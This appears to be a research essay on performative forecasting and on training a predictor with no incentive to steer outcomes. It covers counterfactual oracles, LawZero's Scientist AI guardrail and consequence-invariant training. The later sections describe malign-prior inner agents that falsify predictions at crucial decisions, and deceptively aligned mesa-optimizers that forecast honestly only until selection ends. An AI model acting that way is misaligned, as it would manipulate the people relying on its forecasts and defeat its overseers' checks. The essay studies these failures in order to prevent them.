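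*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests selection among models in tiny environments. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both numbers have a mean of zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But guessing more than 0.5 for one removes the randomness from the other at the next step. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the present squared error, on average, and lowers the error later. In the second environment, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now but a full point less in the next round. The researchers set the learner to count only its present reward, so it should defect every time.

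Ordinary training almost never produced learners that pursued the later benefit. The researchers then added population-based training without changing the loss or the rewards. This outer loop runs many learners side by side and, at intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, learners often gave up present score for future score, and shorter intervals made this more common. A learner that happens to make its own future easier scores higher when the outer loop compares results, so the loop copies it.

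A learner can come to cooperate without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much each action is worth, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although it too counted only the present reward. The learner usually repeated its last move, so cooperating tended to coincide with the good situation that earlier cooperation had created, and Q-learning picked up this correlation.

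Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this with context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that each one's investment benefits whichever learner comes next. This brought behaviour in both tests close to normal, though with ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still reached 20% at times. It did not work in their third environment, a simulated news recommender in which articles change readers' interests and bored readers leave. There the outer loop made click predictions more accurate, but it also changed the readers faster. It caused more change than ordinary training only among learners with more than 60% accuracy, and less change below that level, which is a concern for a proposal that places no limit on accuracy.

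The researchers built the opportunity for influence into these worlds, so the results don't show how often it would arise elsewhere. They show that a safe loss function can stop being safe when someone adds a selection step around it. A company adds such a step if it deploys five versions of M and keeps the one whose forecasts came true most often. It could instead compare the versions on past events, which none of them can influence.

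The evidence is thinner for language models. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give an answer and its confidence in that answer. The reward was one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier loss on the confidence. The model can't change the facts, but it can choose which answer is graded. Under the Brier loss alone, it could score perfectly by giving an answer sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Under the combined reward, an answer with probability r of being right, stated with confidence r, earns r − r(1 − r) = r² on average, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier loss would not ensure this, because an answer with an even chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69, less than the zero earned by an answer sure to be wrong.

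On a set of questions that require combining several documents, the average gap between confidence and success was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correctness. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. These results are encouraging for questions whose answers the model cannot affect. No one seems to have directly tested what happens when developers reward a language model for forecasts that people then act on. Such feedback is already a practical concern, since *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes language-model systems in which updating the model changes the data used to train the next version.

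### Whether a believer may make the trade

Philosophers have debated the same problem for human beliefs. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Hilary Greaves asks what someone should believe if she cares only about accuracy and her beliefs affect the facts. In one case, Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Other children, say ten, are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. Each of them will come out with probability 0.5 if she is certain that the child in front of her exists, and all of them will come out if she is certain that there is no such child.

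If Emily believes her eyes, she has no loss on the first child and an average Brier loss of 0.25 on each of the other ten, for a total of 2.5. If she denies what she sees, she loses 1 on the first child but can predict the others perfectly, so her total is only 1. She therefore seems to need the false belief to be as accurate as possible, and this would be true even with only five children in the summerhouse. Greaves finds that a version of causal decision theory, which judges a choice by what it brings about, gives sensible answers in most of her puzzle cases. But no theory she considers gives the intuitive answer in all of them, and she takes this as a sign that rational belief is not simply whatever belief leads to the most accuracy.

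Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein reply in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2019) that the calculation evaluates the act of adopting a belief instead of the belief itself. Like any act, adopting a belief can be judged by its consequences. But a belief is supposed to fit the facts, so they argue that one should compare it with rival beliefs while holding the facts fixed, which means Emily should believe the child is there. The engineering counterpart is the training step that takes the 0.58 as given.

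This seems right about belief. Emily would still end up with fewer errors if she could make herself believe the child isn't there. That might be a reason to take a pill that had this effect, but it isn't evidence that the child is absent. Under the proposal, D would decide whether to take the pill, and M should keep reporting that the child is there.

### Removing the reward for influence

The oldest engineering remedy is to score only answers that nobody reads. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies this to an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. In its "counterfactual oracle" design, a device occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The rest of the time, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero before reading the answer. The oracle can't gain reward by influencing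 readers, so its best answer is the probability the event would have if nobody read the answer.

Suppose the risk of a bank run is 0.2 when the newspaper prints no forecast. If the oracle answers 0.2 and the newspaper prints that answer, the risk rises to 0.26. Armstrong and O'Rourke found a similar gap between forecast and outcome when they trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6, while the self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for answers that nobody read, but not for those that people read.

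This gap is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), which proposes a variant of the design, observes that someone who asks an oracle about future risks wants predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. Hospital staff, for example, want to know what will happen on ward 4 if nobody receives a warning. However, the design requires an automatic system that can determine the correct answer to every question, and the oracle can learn whether a treatment works only if doctors give the treatment when the answer is hidden. The operators also must not ask a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second's answer.

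Another remedy keeps the answers public and removes the unpredictability term, q(1 − q), from the loss. In the bank example, the loss would then be 0.01 for announcing 1 and zero for announcing 0.5. Nobody knows q, so Boeken and colleagues estimate the remaining loss by comparing the forecast with the observed frequency over several cases and subtracting a correction for chance. Their method needs at least two outcomes for the same forecast, so it suits a hundred similar wards better than a single bank.

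Forecasters can also make their predictions conditional on what people do in response. "If the central bank lends to this bank, the risk is 5%, and otherwise it is 60%" stays true no matter who reads it, as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision to lend. But the forecaster can influence that decision. Adapting an example from Othman and Sandholm, suppose treatment A cures half of patients and treatment B cures a quarter, and a doctor chooses whichever has the higher forecast. If the predictor is honest, the doctor chooses A and the predictor's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it claims that A cures only 20%, the doctor chooses B, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19 because B's result is easier to predict. The lie goes undetected because the doctor never tries A. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can't guarantee honest conditional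 forecasts when the forecast may affect the decision in any way at all.

One fix is to reward the predictor according to how well the patient does. That makes it recommend A, but it also gives M a stake in the outcome, which the proposal was meant to avoid. Hudson suggests a competition between two or more predictors. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so steering the doctor towards an easily predicted case helps them all equally and gives none an advantage. Suppose one predictor falsely says that A cures 20% of patients, another correctly says 50%, and the doctor chooses A based on the higher figure. The first predictor's expected Brier loss is 0.34 and the other's is 0.25, so lying lowers the first predictor's score by 0.09. In a toy environment, this kind of training removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster than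 taking away the reward for it. The central theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Copies of one model might share the same mistakes, and then the competition would not expose them.

### When several forecasts would come true

Removing the reward for influence leaves open which forecast to choose when more than one is self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank whose depositors react more unevenly, so that forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be correct. Retraining that takes outcomes as given ends at 0.1 if the first forecast was below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it was above. The bank's chance of failing then depends on where training happened to begin. Accuracy can't determine the choice, because all three forecasts are accurate, and the ordinary Brier loss is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9.

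Someone therefore has to supply a rule from outside, such as announcing the self-consistent forecast with the lowest risk of a run. This is a decision about what should happen to the bank, so it belongs in D. The rule also has to be mild, because a predictor free to pick among thousands of self-consistent forecasts about a hospital could greatly change what happens there without saying anything false.

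In other cases no single self-consistent forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues give the example of officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half, which prevents those cases. Any forecast above one half is then wrong, and so is any forecast at or below it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such effects made accurate economic forecasting generally impossible. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows, however, that forecasters can always find predictions that are well calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) finds that choosing at random among a modest number of models can always produce a stable result, even when no single model would be stable. Neither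 finding guarantees a result that people would want.

### Harm from a predictor that ignores its influence

A predictor with no incentive to influence anything can still cause harm. The table below compares the methods on the original bank, again assuming a 20% risk when the newspaper prints nothing.

| How the builder scores or trains the predictor | Forecast printed | Resulting risk of a run |
|---|---|---|
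| Brier score, counting its influence | 0 or 1 | 0.10 or 0.90 |
| Logarithmic score, counting its influence | about 0.04 or 0.96 | about 0.13 or 0.87 |
| Outcome taken as given | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Counterfactual oracle | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The third predictor is honest and accurate and has nothing to gain from a bank run, but printing its forecast raises the risk of one from 20% to 50%. Its score would not show this as a failure. The bank would have been safer with the manipulative predictor that happened to print 0.

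Krueger and colleagues cite a real medical example of the danger from earlier work by Caruana and colleagues. Patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk of dying from pneumonia because doctors already treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the prediction to treat them less aggressively would have taken away the care that had lowered their risk.

So M should predict the effects of its announcements as it would predict the effects of a drug, but its training should give it no reward for those effects. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, and its consequence-invariant training aims to remove any such reward. Causal influence diagrams, which map the paths from an answer to a score, can help a builder check whether the reward has returned. For the bank, M would report a risk of 0.2 if the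 paper prints no forecast and 0.1 + 0.8p if it prints p. D, or an editor, could then decide to print nothing. M's claims about the forecasts that the paper never prints would remain untested, like the claim about treatment A, so the builder would still need to ensure by other means that M had no incentive to skew them.

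## Training a predictor with no stake in outcomes: Scientist AI

The proposal needs an M with no incentive to skew its claims, including its claims about forecasts that nobody will ever print. Scientist AI is the most developed plan for building one. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, leads the work at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in 2025. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said, "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety."

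Bengio, Cohen and colleagues set out a first version of Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They treated agency as a mix of intelligence, goals and means of affecting the world, and wanted a system that had plenty of intelligence but lacked the other two. Its world model would generate causal theories, and its inference machine would use them to answer questions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published in the summer of 2026, Bengio and colleagues kept that aim, worked out the requirements for training, and added a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

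On the Scientist AI account, unwanted goals come from both stages of a language model's training. A model that learns to imitate human writing can pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding answers that evaluators approve of favours answers that influence the evaluators. Scientist AI changes the training data to address the first problem and restricts what training may reward to address the second.

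### Separating claims from facts

Before training, a process called contextualization rewrites every source as one of two kinds of record. A factual observation gives a measured value, the output of a computation, or a proven result. A communication act records that a particular source said something, along with the venue and the date. Most text becomes a communication act. For example, a Flat Earth FAQ's false claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards becomes a true record that the FAQ made this claim in 2025.

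The difference matters whenever people have a reason to misreport, as the Mongolian hospitals did. Suppose a hospital fines wards for outbreaks, and one ward has a 20% chance of having one. The ward's manager will write "no outbreak" with probability 0.95 if there is none and 0.7 if there is one. A system that imitates reports should assign "no outbreak" a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.90. If the manager does write "no outbreak", Bayes' rule lowers the chance of an outbreak from 20% to 0.14/0.90, or about 16%, whereas a system that took the report as fact would put it at zero. Contextualization lets a predictor learn from what the manager writes without copying the misreporting, and users can ask about the outbreak and the report separately.

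This works only if the predictor distinguishes the two questions. Outside mathematics and formal science, nearly all the data consists of communication acts, so the predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as another way of asking what people say about X. To prevent this, whenever a source asserts X, training must include the truth of X as a possible hidden cause of the assertion. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour explanations based on facts over imitation because one fact can explain many records. If a disinfectant kills a certain bacterium, that fact accounts for trial results, nurses' remarks and the manufacturer's brochure in five languages. They present this as an assumption to test, for instance by checking whether paraphrasing or translating a question changes the answer. The assumption seems weakest where the only evidence is what people say, since a rumour that everyone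 copied also explains many records.

### How the predictor answers

The predictor, Q, takes a context x and a statement y and returns a probability, Q(y | x). Its target is the Bayesian posterior Pₙ(y | x), which comes from starting with a broad prior over causal models of the world, such as one that favours short descriptions, and updating it on a fixed set of n records. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly, so Q is a neural network that approximates it. The design calls for a training loss, J, that is zero only when Q matches the posterior on every question. An answer that is honest in this sense can still be wrong, but it depends on the prior, the data and the available computing power, not on what happens after someone reads it.

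For harder questions, a second trained model, the Explainer, generates statements that might bear on the answer, and Q estimates their probabilities. Suppose someone asks whether a new disinfectant will reduce infections on ward 4, and Q's immediate answer is 0.75. The Explainer then generates the statement that the ward's bacteria are resistant. Q gives this a probability of 0.3, and it gives infections a 0.1 chance of falling if the bacteria are resistant and a 0.8 chance if they aren't. To be consistent with these estimates, Q's answer should be 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59. Training penalizes such inconsistencies, which pushes Q towards consistent probabilities. The system can also show users the statement about resistance so that they can check the reasoning.

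### Deciding whether to release an answer

Q's answers reach the world only through a scaffold, which is separate code with explicit criteria that people can audit. In the proposal's terms, the scaffold is part of D. The scaffold's main safety check is a guardrail that uses Q's forecasts of harm to decide whether to withhold an answer.

Consider again the bank whose risk of a run is 0.2 if the newspaper prints nothing. The scaffold first looks for a forecast that would still be correct after publication, which is 0.5. It then asks Q for the probability of a harmful event H, here the run, with and without that forecast. The guardrail compares the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of the two probabilities:

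ln(0.5/0.5) − ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 1.39.

If the increase reaches a threshold α, say 0.5, the system withholds the forecast, and the bank's risk stays at 20%. Using log-odds makes the guardrail sensitive to rare disasters, because tripling a risk of one in a million counts about as much as tripling a risk of 1%.

The rule treats withholding an answer as safe. That suits the bank better than ward 4, where people may die if a warning is withheld. Bengio and colleagues leave such cases to a separate analysis. Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If α is 0.05 and 100 answers each raise the log-odds by 0.04, the guardrail releases all of them. If the increases add up, they turn a 1% risk into a 36% risk. The safety argument therefore needs a further assumption, that the guardrail would keep the total increase acceptable if Q matched the posterior exactly.

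### What training must ignore

The guardrail is only as good as Q's forecasts of harm, so training must not encourage Q to distort them. Consequence invariance is meant to prevent this by requiring that training never select a predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. Training uses a fixed dataset, and no result from deployment feeds back into the same run. Builders can't use outcomes after deployment to choose among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. If an outbreak follows a forecast about ward 4, the dataset for a later run may include the outbreak as an ordinary record.

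The rule covers predicted consequences as well as real ones. Training may penalize Q for inaccurately estimating what would happen if the newspaper printed 0.5, but not for giving an answer that would make depositors panic. People could still reintroduce selection by consequences after training by keeping whichever deployed predictor had the best results, as the outer loop of Krueger and colleagues did.

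Bengio and colleagues define invariance mathematically using a "shuffle," which rearranges possible futures but leaves the past and every prior probability unchanged. A training process is invariant if it treats a predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike. Suppose training scored predictor A above an equally accurate predictor B because A's answers tend to bring about event E instead of an equally likely event F. Swapping E and F would reverse the two scores. An invariant score stays the same under this swap, so it can't favor a predictor for bringing about E instead of F.

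The posterior is invariant, because a shuffle changes neither the prior nor the data. A useless predictor that answers 0.5 to everything is invariant too. A partly trained network will almost certainly not be invariant, because its errors are lopsided. The design therefore applies the invariance requirement to the training process instead. Outsiders would find it hard to tell from the predictor's answers whether the training process meets that requirement. The exact relation between the mathematical symmetry and the practical rule against feedback is also an open question.

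### A predictor that cannot steer off centre

A toy example shows how the symmetry limits steering. A marker moves along the whole numbers, one step left or right each turn. The predictor outputs a probability that the next step is to the right, and the actual probability equals that output if it is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is correct, so accuracy does not prevent the predictor from steering. It could bring the marker to +10 by outputting 3/4 whenever the marker is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

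Consequence invariance rules this out. Let the forecast at position z be 1/2 + b(z), where b(z) is the pull to the right. Exchanging left and right is a shuffle, so an invariant predictor must satisfy b(−z) = −b(z). The steering predictor forecasts 3/4 at both 5 and −5, because both positions are below 10. Its pull is therefore 1/4 at both, but invariance would require a pull of −1/4 at −5.

An invariant predictor can still pull the marker towards zero, which is its own mirror image. It can also pull the marker towards +10 when the marker is right of zero and towards −10 when it is left of zero, if the pulls match. The symmetry prevents the predictor from favouring one of two mirror-image outcomes over the other, so it offers little protection when both are harmful or when the harmful outcome is in the middle.

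The protection depends on how many relevant symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. If the marker instead moves around a ring and starts from a random position, every position is equivalent, so an invariant predictor can't favour any of them. A hospital has fewer useful symmetries. Pure chance events always allow some shuffles, but swapping infection and health would generally break the laws of biology that the shuffle has to preserve. The example also assumes that every possible announcement was equally likely before deployment.

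### The safety bound

Even if training never rewards consequences, it could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The main theorem limits the probability of this. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with withholding every answer. The theorem sorts all possible predictors into bands with similar training losses and states that, at every step of training,

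Pr(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Training loss | Chance that training is now in this band | Dangerous at the start, per million | Increase due to training | Dangerous now, per million |
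|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 0.1 | 5 times | 0.5 |
| Medium | 30% | 0.4 | 50 times | 20 |
| Low | 60% | 0.2 | 20 times | 4 |

Weighting the last column by the chance of being in each band gives a probability of about 8.5 in a million. Multiplying the largest starting fraction, 0.4 per million, by the largest increase, 50, gives the bound of 20 in a million. The proof does the same with symbols. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is simple algebra once one grants that a suitable C_bad exists. It does not establish that either factor is small, so the argument depends on its assumptions. If R_shell were 1 in 1,000 and C_bad were 2,000, the bound would be 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

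This theorem is meant to cover training that stops before reaching the posterior, as real training does. With enough computing power to reach it, the deployed system would be as safe as a guardrail using the posterior itself, so the design wouldn't need the theorem.

### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

The argument for a small R_shell is that the harms in question require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where severe harm requires wrongly approving 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

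They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the fraction could be much larger, because a single fault can cause all 10,000 errors. If 1 predictor in 10,000 has failed to learn that constant flattery can harm a depressed person, and this is enough to let the harmful messages through, then R_shell is at least 1 in 10,000, and that predictor would be dangerous even though it has no goal.

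An appendix makes the argument geometrically. Suppose Q answers 10,000 questions and 100 of them matter for the harm. Among predictors with the same total squared error, if all ways of distributing that error are equally likely, an average of 1% of it will fall on those 100 questions. If a predictor is dangerous only when at least 5% falls there, the appendix's formula gives a dangerous fraction below 10^−89. This result does not hold if errors are easier to make on those questions than on others. If the 100 questions typically account for 5% of the error, dangerous predictors are common. To reduce this risk, the design requires training to give the safety questions a minimum weight.

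The argument for a small C_bad is that training includes no signal about which predictors are dangerous. It could favour dangerous ones only if danger happened to correlate with something that does affect training, such as the steepness of the loss. Builders could look for such correlations by checking whether these features predict a harmless stand-in for danger. But the absence of a reward for danger doesn't prove that C_bad is small. R_shell has a separate problem at low losses, where it concerns random networks that happen to predict as well as trained ones. These networks are far too rare to find by random sampling, and some may reach a low loss by containing inner optimizers, which search for ways to achieve a goal.

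Experiments could refute the assumptions more easily than confirm them. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting many training runs from different random weights and searching for dangerous predictors with similar losses. Finding many would show that they are not rare, but finding none in 100 independent runs would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 3% are dangerous. Showing at the same confidence that fewer than 20 in a million are dangerous would take about 150,000 runs with none found, even if the search never missed one.

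### What the safety argument leaves open

The paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for it. Deciding whether to label a statement as a fact or a claim can be difficult. A hospital database might show that ward 4 had no bloodstream infections last week. If contextualization labels this as a fact when the laboratory received no blood samples, M will learn the distorted count as the truth.

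Another gap is latent knowledge, information inside a network that its answers don't reveal. The Explainer helps by putting the reasons for an answer into words, and training penalizes reasons whose probabilities don't support the conclusion. Beliefs the network never expresses in language could still escape this check. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, accepts that such a system may withhold knowledge but maintains that it won't lie. The formal result behind this claim is weaker. It shows, for example, that with enough training Q will very rarely be more than 95% sure of something to which the posterior gives less than 90%. Even this assumes that Q converges to the posterior on the questions users typically ask. Q may still give overconfident answers to unusual questions, and a guardrail may be most needed in unusual situations.

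The bound measures danger by the posterior's forecasts, so it can miss hazards that the data don't reveal. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, interactions among several predictors, or agents built on top of Q. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes these exclusions less fully and adds that the organisation is already working on agentic extensions. It also claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which goes further than the theorem. Under the theorem, a more accurate predictor is safer only if dangerous predictors are rare at its level of loss and training doesn't make them much more common.

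Designers also have to define H. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm able to withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. The scaffold can use a less robust definition because it uses H only to veto answers and does not search for the action that minimizes it. Using H this way is a form of mildness, which would be lost if someone connected the same definition to a maximizer.

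### Objections from outside

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, which appears to critique the 2025 version, argues that even an honest answer can be dangerous. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent to do the work. In the 2026 design, Q gives probabilities, and the guardrail can withhold an answer that would make harm more likely. This helps if H covers the harm and Q predicts it. The critic also found it strange that an AI unable to model itself could predict the world. The 2026 design avoids this problem because Q has to predict the effects of its own published answers.

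The critique also argues that nobody can learn the correct causes from correlations without causal assumptions or actions. One commenter replied that an AI can learn a lot by assuming that causes generally come before effects and that people usually use causal language correctly. The response was that an AI relying on these assumptions would only index human knowledge and would not be a scientist. The objection is weaker when the dataset includes randomized trials, since these record what happened when people intervened. Q can learn from such trials without running any itself, but it will still lack evidence about many treatments that no one has tried.

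The critic also expects LawZero to fall behind laboratories whose systems seek out information for themselves. Bengio and colleagues answer that the scaffold can search databases and run tools while Q only receives the results. If this approach is slower or less capable, the guardrail will be worse too. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

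A more basic objection is that there is no sharp line between predicting and acting. A program that grades chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a chess player if someone always plays the move it grades highest. Similarly, Q could become part of an agent if code regularly acts on its answers. Q may also learn a lot about pursuing goals by predicting people who pursue them. And if several world models fit the data, a predictor that only approximates the posterior might influence its users by choosing which model to answer from. The exact posterior doesn't allow this choice, because it weights all the models by their probabilities.

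The best reply is that agency comes in degrees and training affects the degree. Training a system for years on a company's share price, with constant feedback, strongly selects for the ability to change the world. Training on fixed records selects for that ability much less, so an accidental agent is less likely, though still possible. This advantage may shrink if a predictor trained on fixed records needs far more computing power to be equally useful, since the extra training would give planning more opportunity to emerge.

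### The evidence so far

There is no publicly known implementation of the full design or experiment on it. LawZero's *Research* lists papers about the approach but no trained Scientist AI. The organisation has new resources for building one. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and testing the core components, and BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports government funding of 300 million Canadian dollars. Bengio and colleagues suggest that researchers could get early evidence by further training an existing language model on contextualized data, although the full design would not start from such a model.

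*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested the more general idea of using predictions to block dangerous actions. It studied language-model agents whose guardrails used a world model to predict the results of actions. The guardrails sometimes helped, but giving the predictions more influence did not consistently improve safety. The benefit varied between models and environments, and the guardrails could reduce the number of tasks the agents completed and made the agents substantially more expensive to run. The experiments did not test Scientist AI's training method, so they don't show whether it keeps goals out of the predictor.

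## Searching for hypotheses without training a planner

A predictor can only weigh the explanations it has. In Scientist AI, the Explainer supplies them, and any version of M needs a similar way to search for hypotheses. Suppose six patients on ward 4 catch the same rare bacterium in a month, though they shared no nurse, room or equipment. The bacterium is spreading through a drainpipe that connects their sinks, a route that isn't on anyone's list of usual causes.

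Finding such an explanation may take a powerful search. *My decomposition of the alignment problem* argues that a powerful AI will have a general-purpose search module, because an agent that keeps learning about the world keeps discovering new subgoals. Such a module takes any target and returns a way to reach it, so it does science when the target is "explain these infections" but becomes the planner that the proposal is meant to keep out of M when the target is "empty the infection register".

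Strong search might bring goals into M in three ways. The hypotheses it finds might contain agents that shape the forecasts, training for accuracy might produce a network with an aim of its own, or discovery might be impossible without choosing thoughts for their usefulness. The evidence and remedies differ for each.

### Hypotheses with agents inside

Most agents in a hypothesis are harmless. For example, M has to represent the ward manager who writes "no outbreak" to avoid a fine, or it will misread the reports. An agent in a hypothesis is dangerous if it computes M's forecast and chooses that forecast for its effects.

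Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that this would happen to an idealized predictor using the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The prior treats every computer program as a hypothesis and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. The predictor keeps the programs that have reproduced the data so far and averages their predictions by weight. Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

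1. Running time costs nothing, so a program that simulates a whole universe can have a large weight if it is short. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Xu estimates that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way of reading off an output would take about 16 bytes, and he considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range.
2. The inhabitants of some such universes work out their own physics. They realize that if a simple rule reads its output from a certain place, whatever they do there becomes a prediction in somebody's universal prior.
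3. Some of them want influence over other universes. They look for important decisions that rely on the prior, and they put accurate predictions of the decision-maker's data in the places most likely to be outputs. Their program keeps its weight because it keeps being right.
4. When a crucial decision comes, they change the prediction.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use of the predictor that would attract them. People ask it what a person in a sealed room would write after thinking for a year, and then act on the answer.

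An honest program that simulates our universe directly has the advantage of not needing a second universe, but it must specify which data it is predicting, such as the records of one hospital computer, and that takes many bits. The inhabitants save some of these bits by considering only data that matter to important decisions. Xu guesses that they would concentrate on between one in a million and one in a billion universes, and on one decision in a thousand, which together would save them 30 to 40 bits.

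Suppose the honest program needs 250 bits for physics and 150 to locate the computer, or 400 in all. The rival needs 280 bits for its universe and output but only 110 to locate the computer, or 390 in all. Because the rival is 10 bits shorter, its weight is 2^10, or about 1,000, times the honest program's. If the rival needs 130 bits to locate the computer, the honest program is ahead by the same factor. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones.

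The well-known guarantee for Solomonoff's predictor gives little protection here. If the honest program is always right, the predictor's total logarithmic loss can't exceed 400 bits, the program's length. Suppose the rival, which has 1,000 times the honest program's weight, makes one false prediction with complete confidence. The predictor loses about 10 bits and discards the rival, but the hospital has already acted on the prediction. The guarantee would allow 40 such episodes. A commenter on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) notes that an inner agent can wait as long as it likes before making its false prediction.

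### Replies to the malign-prior argument

One objection is that a program that predicts well and then turns malign must be longer than one that keeps predicting well. Xu answers that the program only has to specify the universe. The universe's inhabitants decide to change the prediction, so their decision adds nothing to the program's length. He also doubts that civilizations with opposing aims would cancel each other out, since the one with the shortest program might outweigh all the others.

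A harder problem for the inhabitants is that they can't see their program's output. Separate instructions write the output and run the simulated world, so nothing in that world reveals which place in it determines the output, or whether an event there writes a 0 or a 1. Christiano replied that the inhabitants could try many channels and needed only a tiny fraction of them to work, since a camera on Earth also matches only a tiny fraction of the possible output rules. His critic answered that sensible agents would not bet resources on guesses they could never check, and that Christiano's story repeatedly replaced their judgement with coin flips.

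*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* argues that no computer can calculate the universal prior, so the inhabitants can't simulate anyone using it and don't know how to use their influence over it. They could simulate people using a practical substitute, but they couldn't influence its predictions, because a practical predictor would favour fast programs and theirs is extremely slow, since it has to run a whole universe. One commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require a full simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will win its trust without building a copy of it.

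Wyeth at first rejected Christiano's argument but later took it more seriously. Solomonoff's prior doesn't include the assumption that the predictor runs on a computer, so it allows for data from anywhere, even the inside of a star. A hypothesis in which agents deliberately simulate decision-makers explains why the data come from a decision-maker's sensors, which gives it an arguably undeserved advantage. But Wyeth also notes that the hostile universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have computing power to spare, and contain a civilization that cares a great deal about other universes. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

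That verdict is sensible for a predictor nobody can build. But dropping the universal prior might not end the worry. Matolcsi (2024) believes that the part about Solomonoff induction isn't essential to the argument (*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*).

A practical predictor could limit the length and running time of its programs. One of Wyeth's commenters observes that it would still do nearly as well as any program within those limits. Another answers that the time limit rules out programs that simulate our universe, which would take far too long to run. The search might then succeed only by finding a faster learning procedure, which would have its own prior and perhaps its own goals.

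### Whether training for accuracy produces an optimizer

Neural networks raise the same possibility. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes training as a search over networks that may find a "mesa-optimizer", a network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. That objective may differ from the one used in training, as long as the two lead to similar behaviour on the training data.

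A malign prior would corrupt even a perfect Bayesian predictor, so more computing power would not help. A builder would address this problem by changing the prior. A mesa-optimizer is one way a real network can fall short of a perfect Bayesian predictor, and a builder would address it by changing or checking the training.

Internal search alone does not make a predictor dangerous. A network trained to predict a ward manager's rotas may learn to solve scheduling problems. It searches for a rota that meets the manager's aims in order to predict what the manager will do, just as a novelist can work out a murderer's plan without wanting anyone dead. The network becomes dangerous if it also searches over its own possible answers and picks them for their effects.

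Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for the most troubling case, which they call deceptive alignment. The network must have an objective that extends beyond the current training update, understand that training is selecting it, and expect the selection to end. Until the selection ends, such a network would forecast honestly, because honest forecasts preserve it. Consequence-invariant training would never reward the network for its aim, but it wouldn't penalize the network either as long as its answers matched an honest predictor's.

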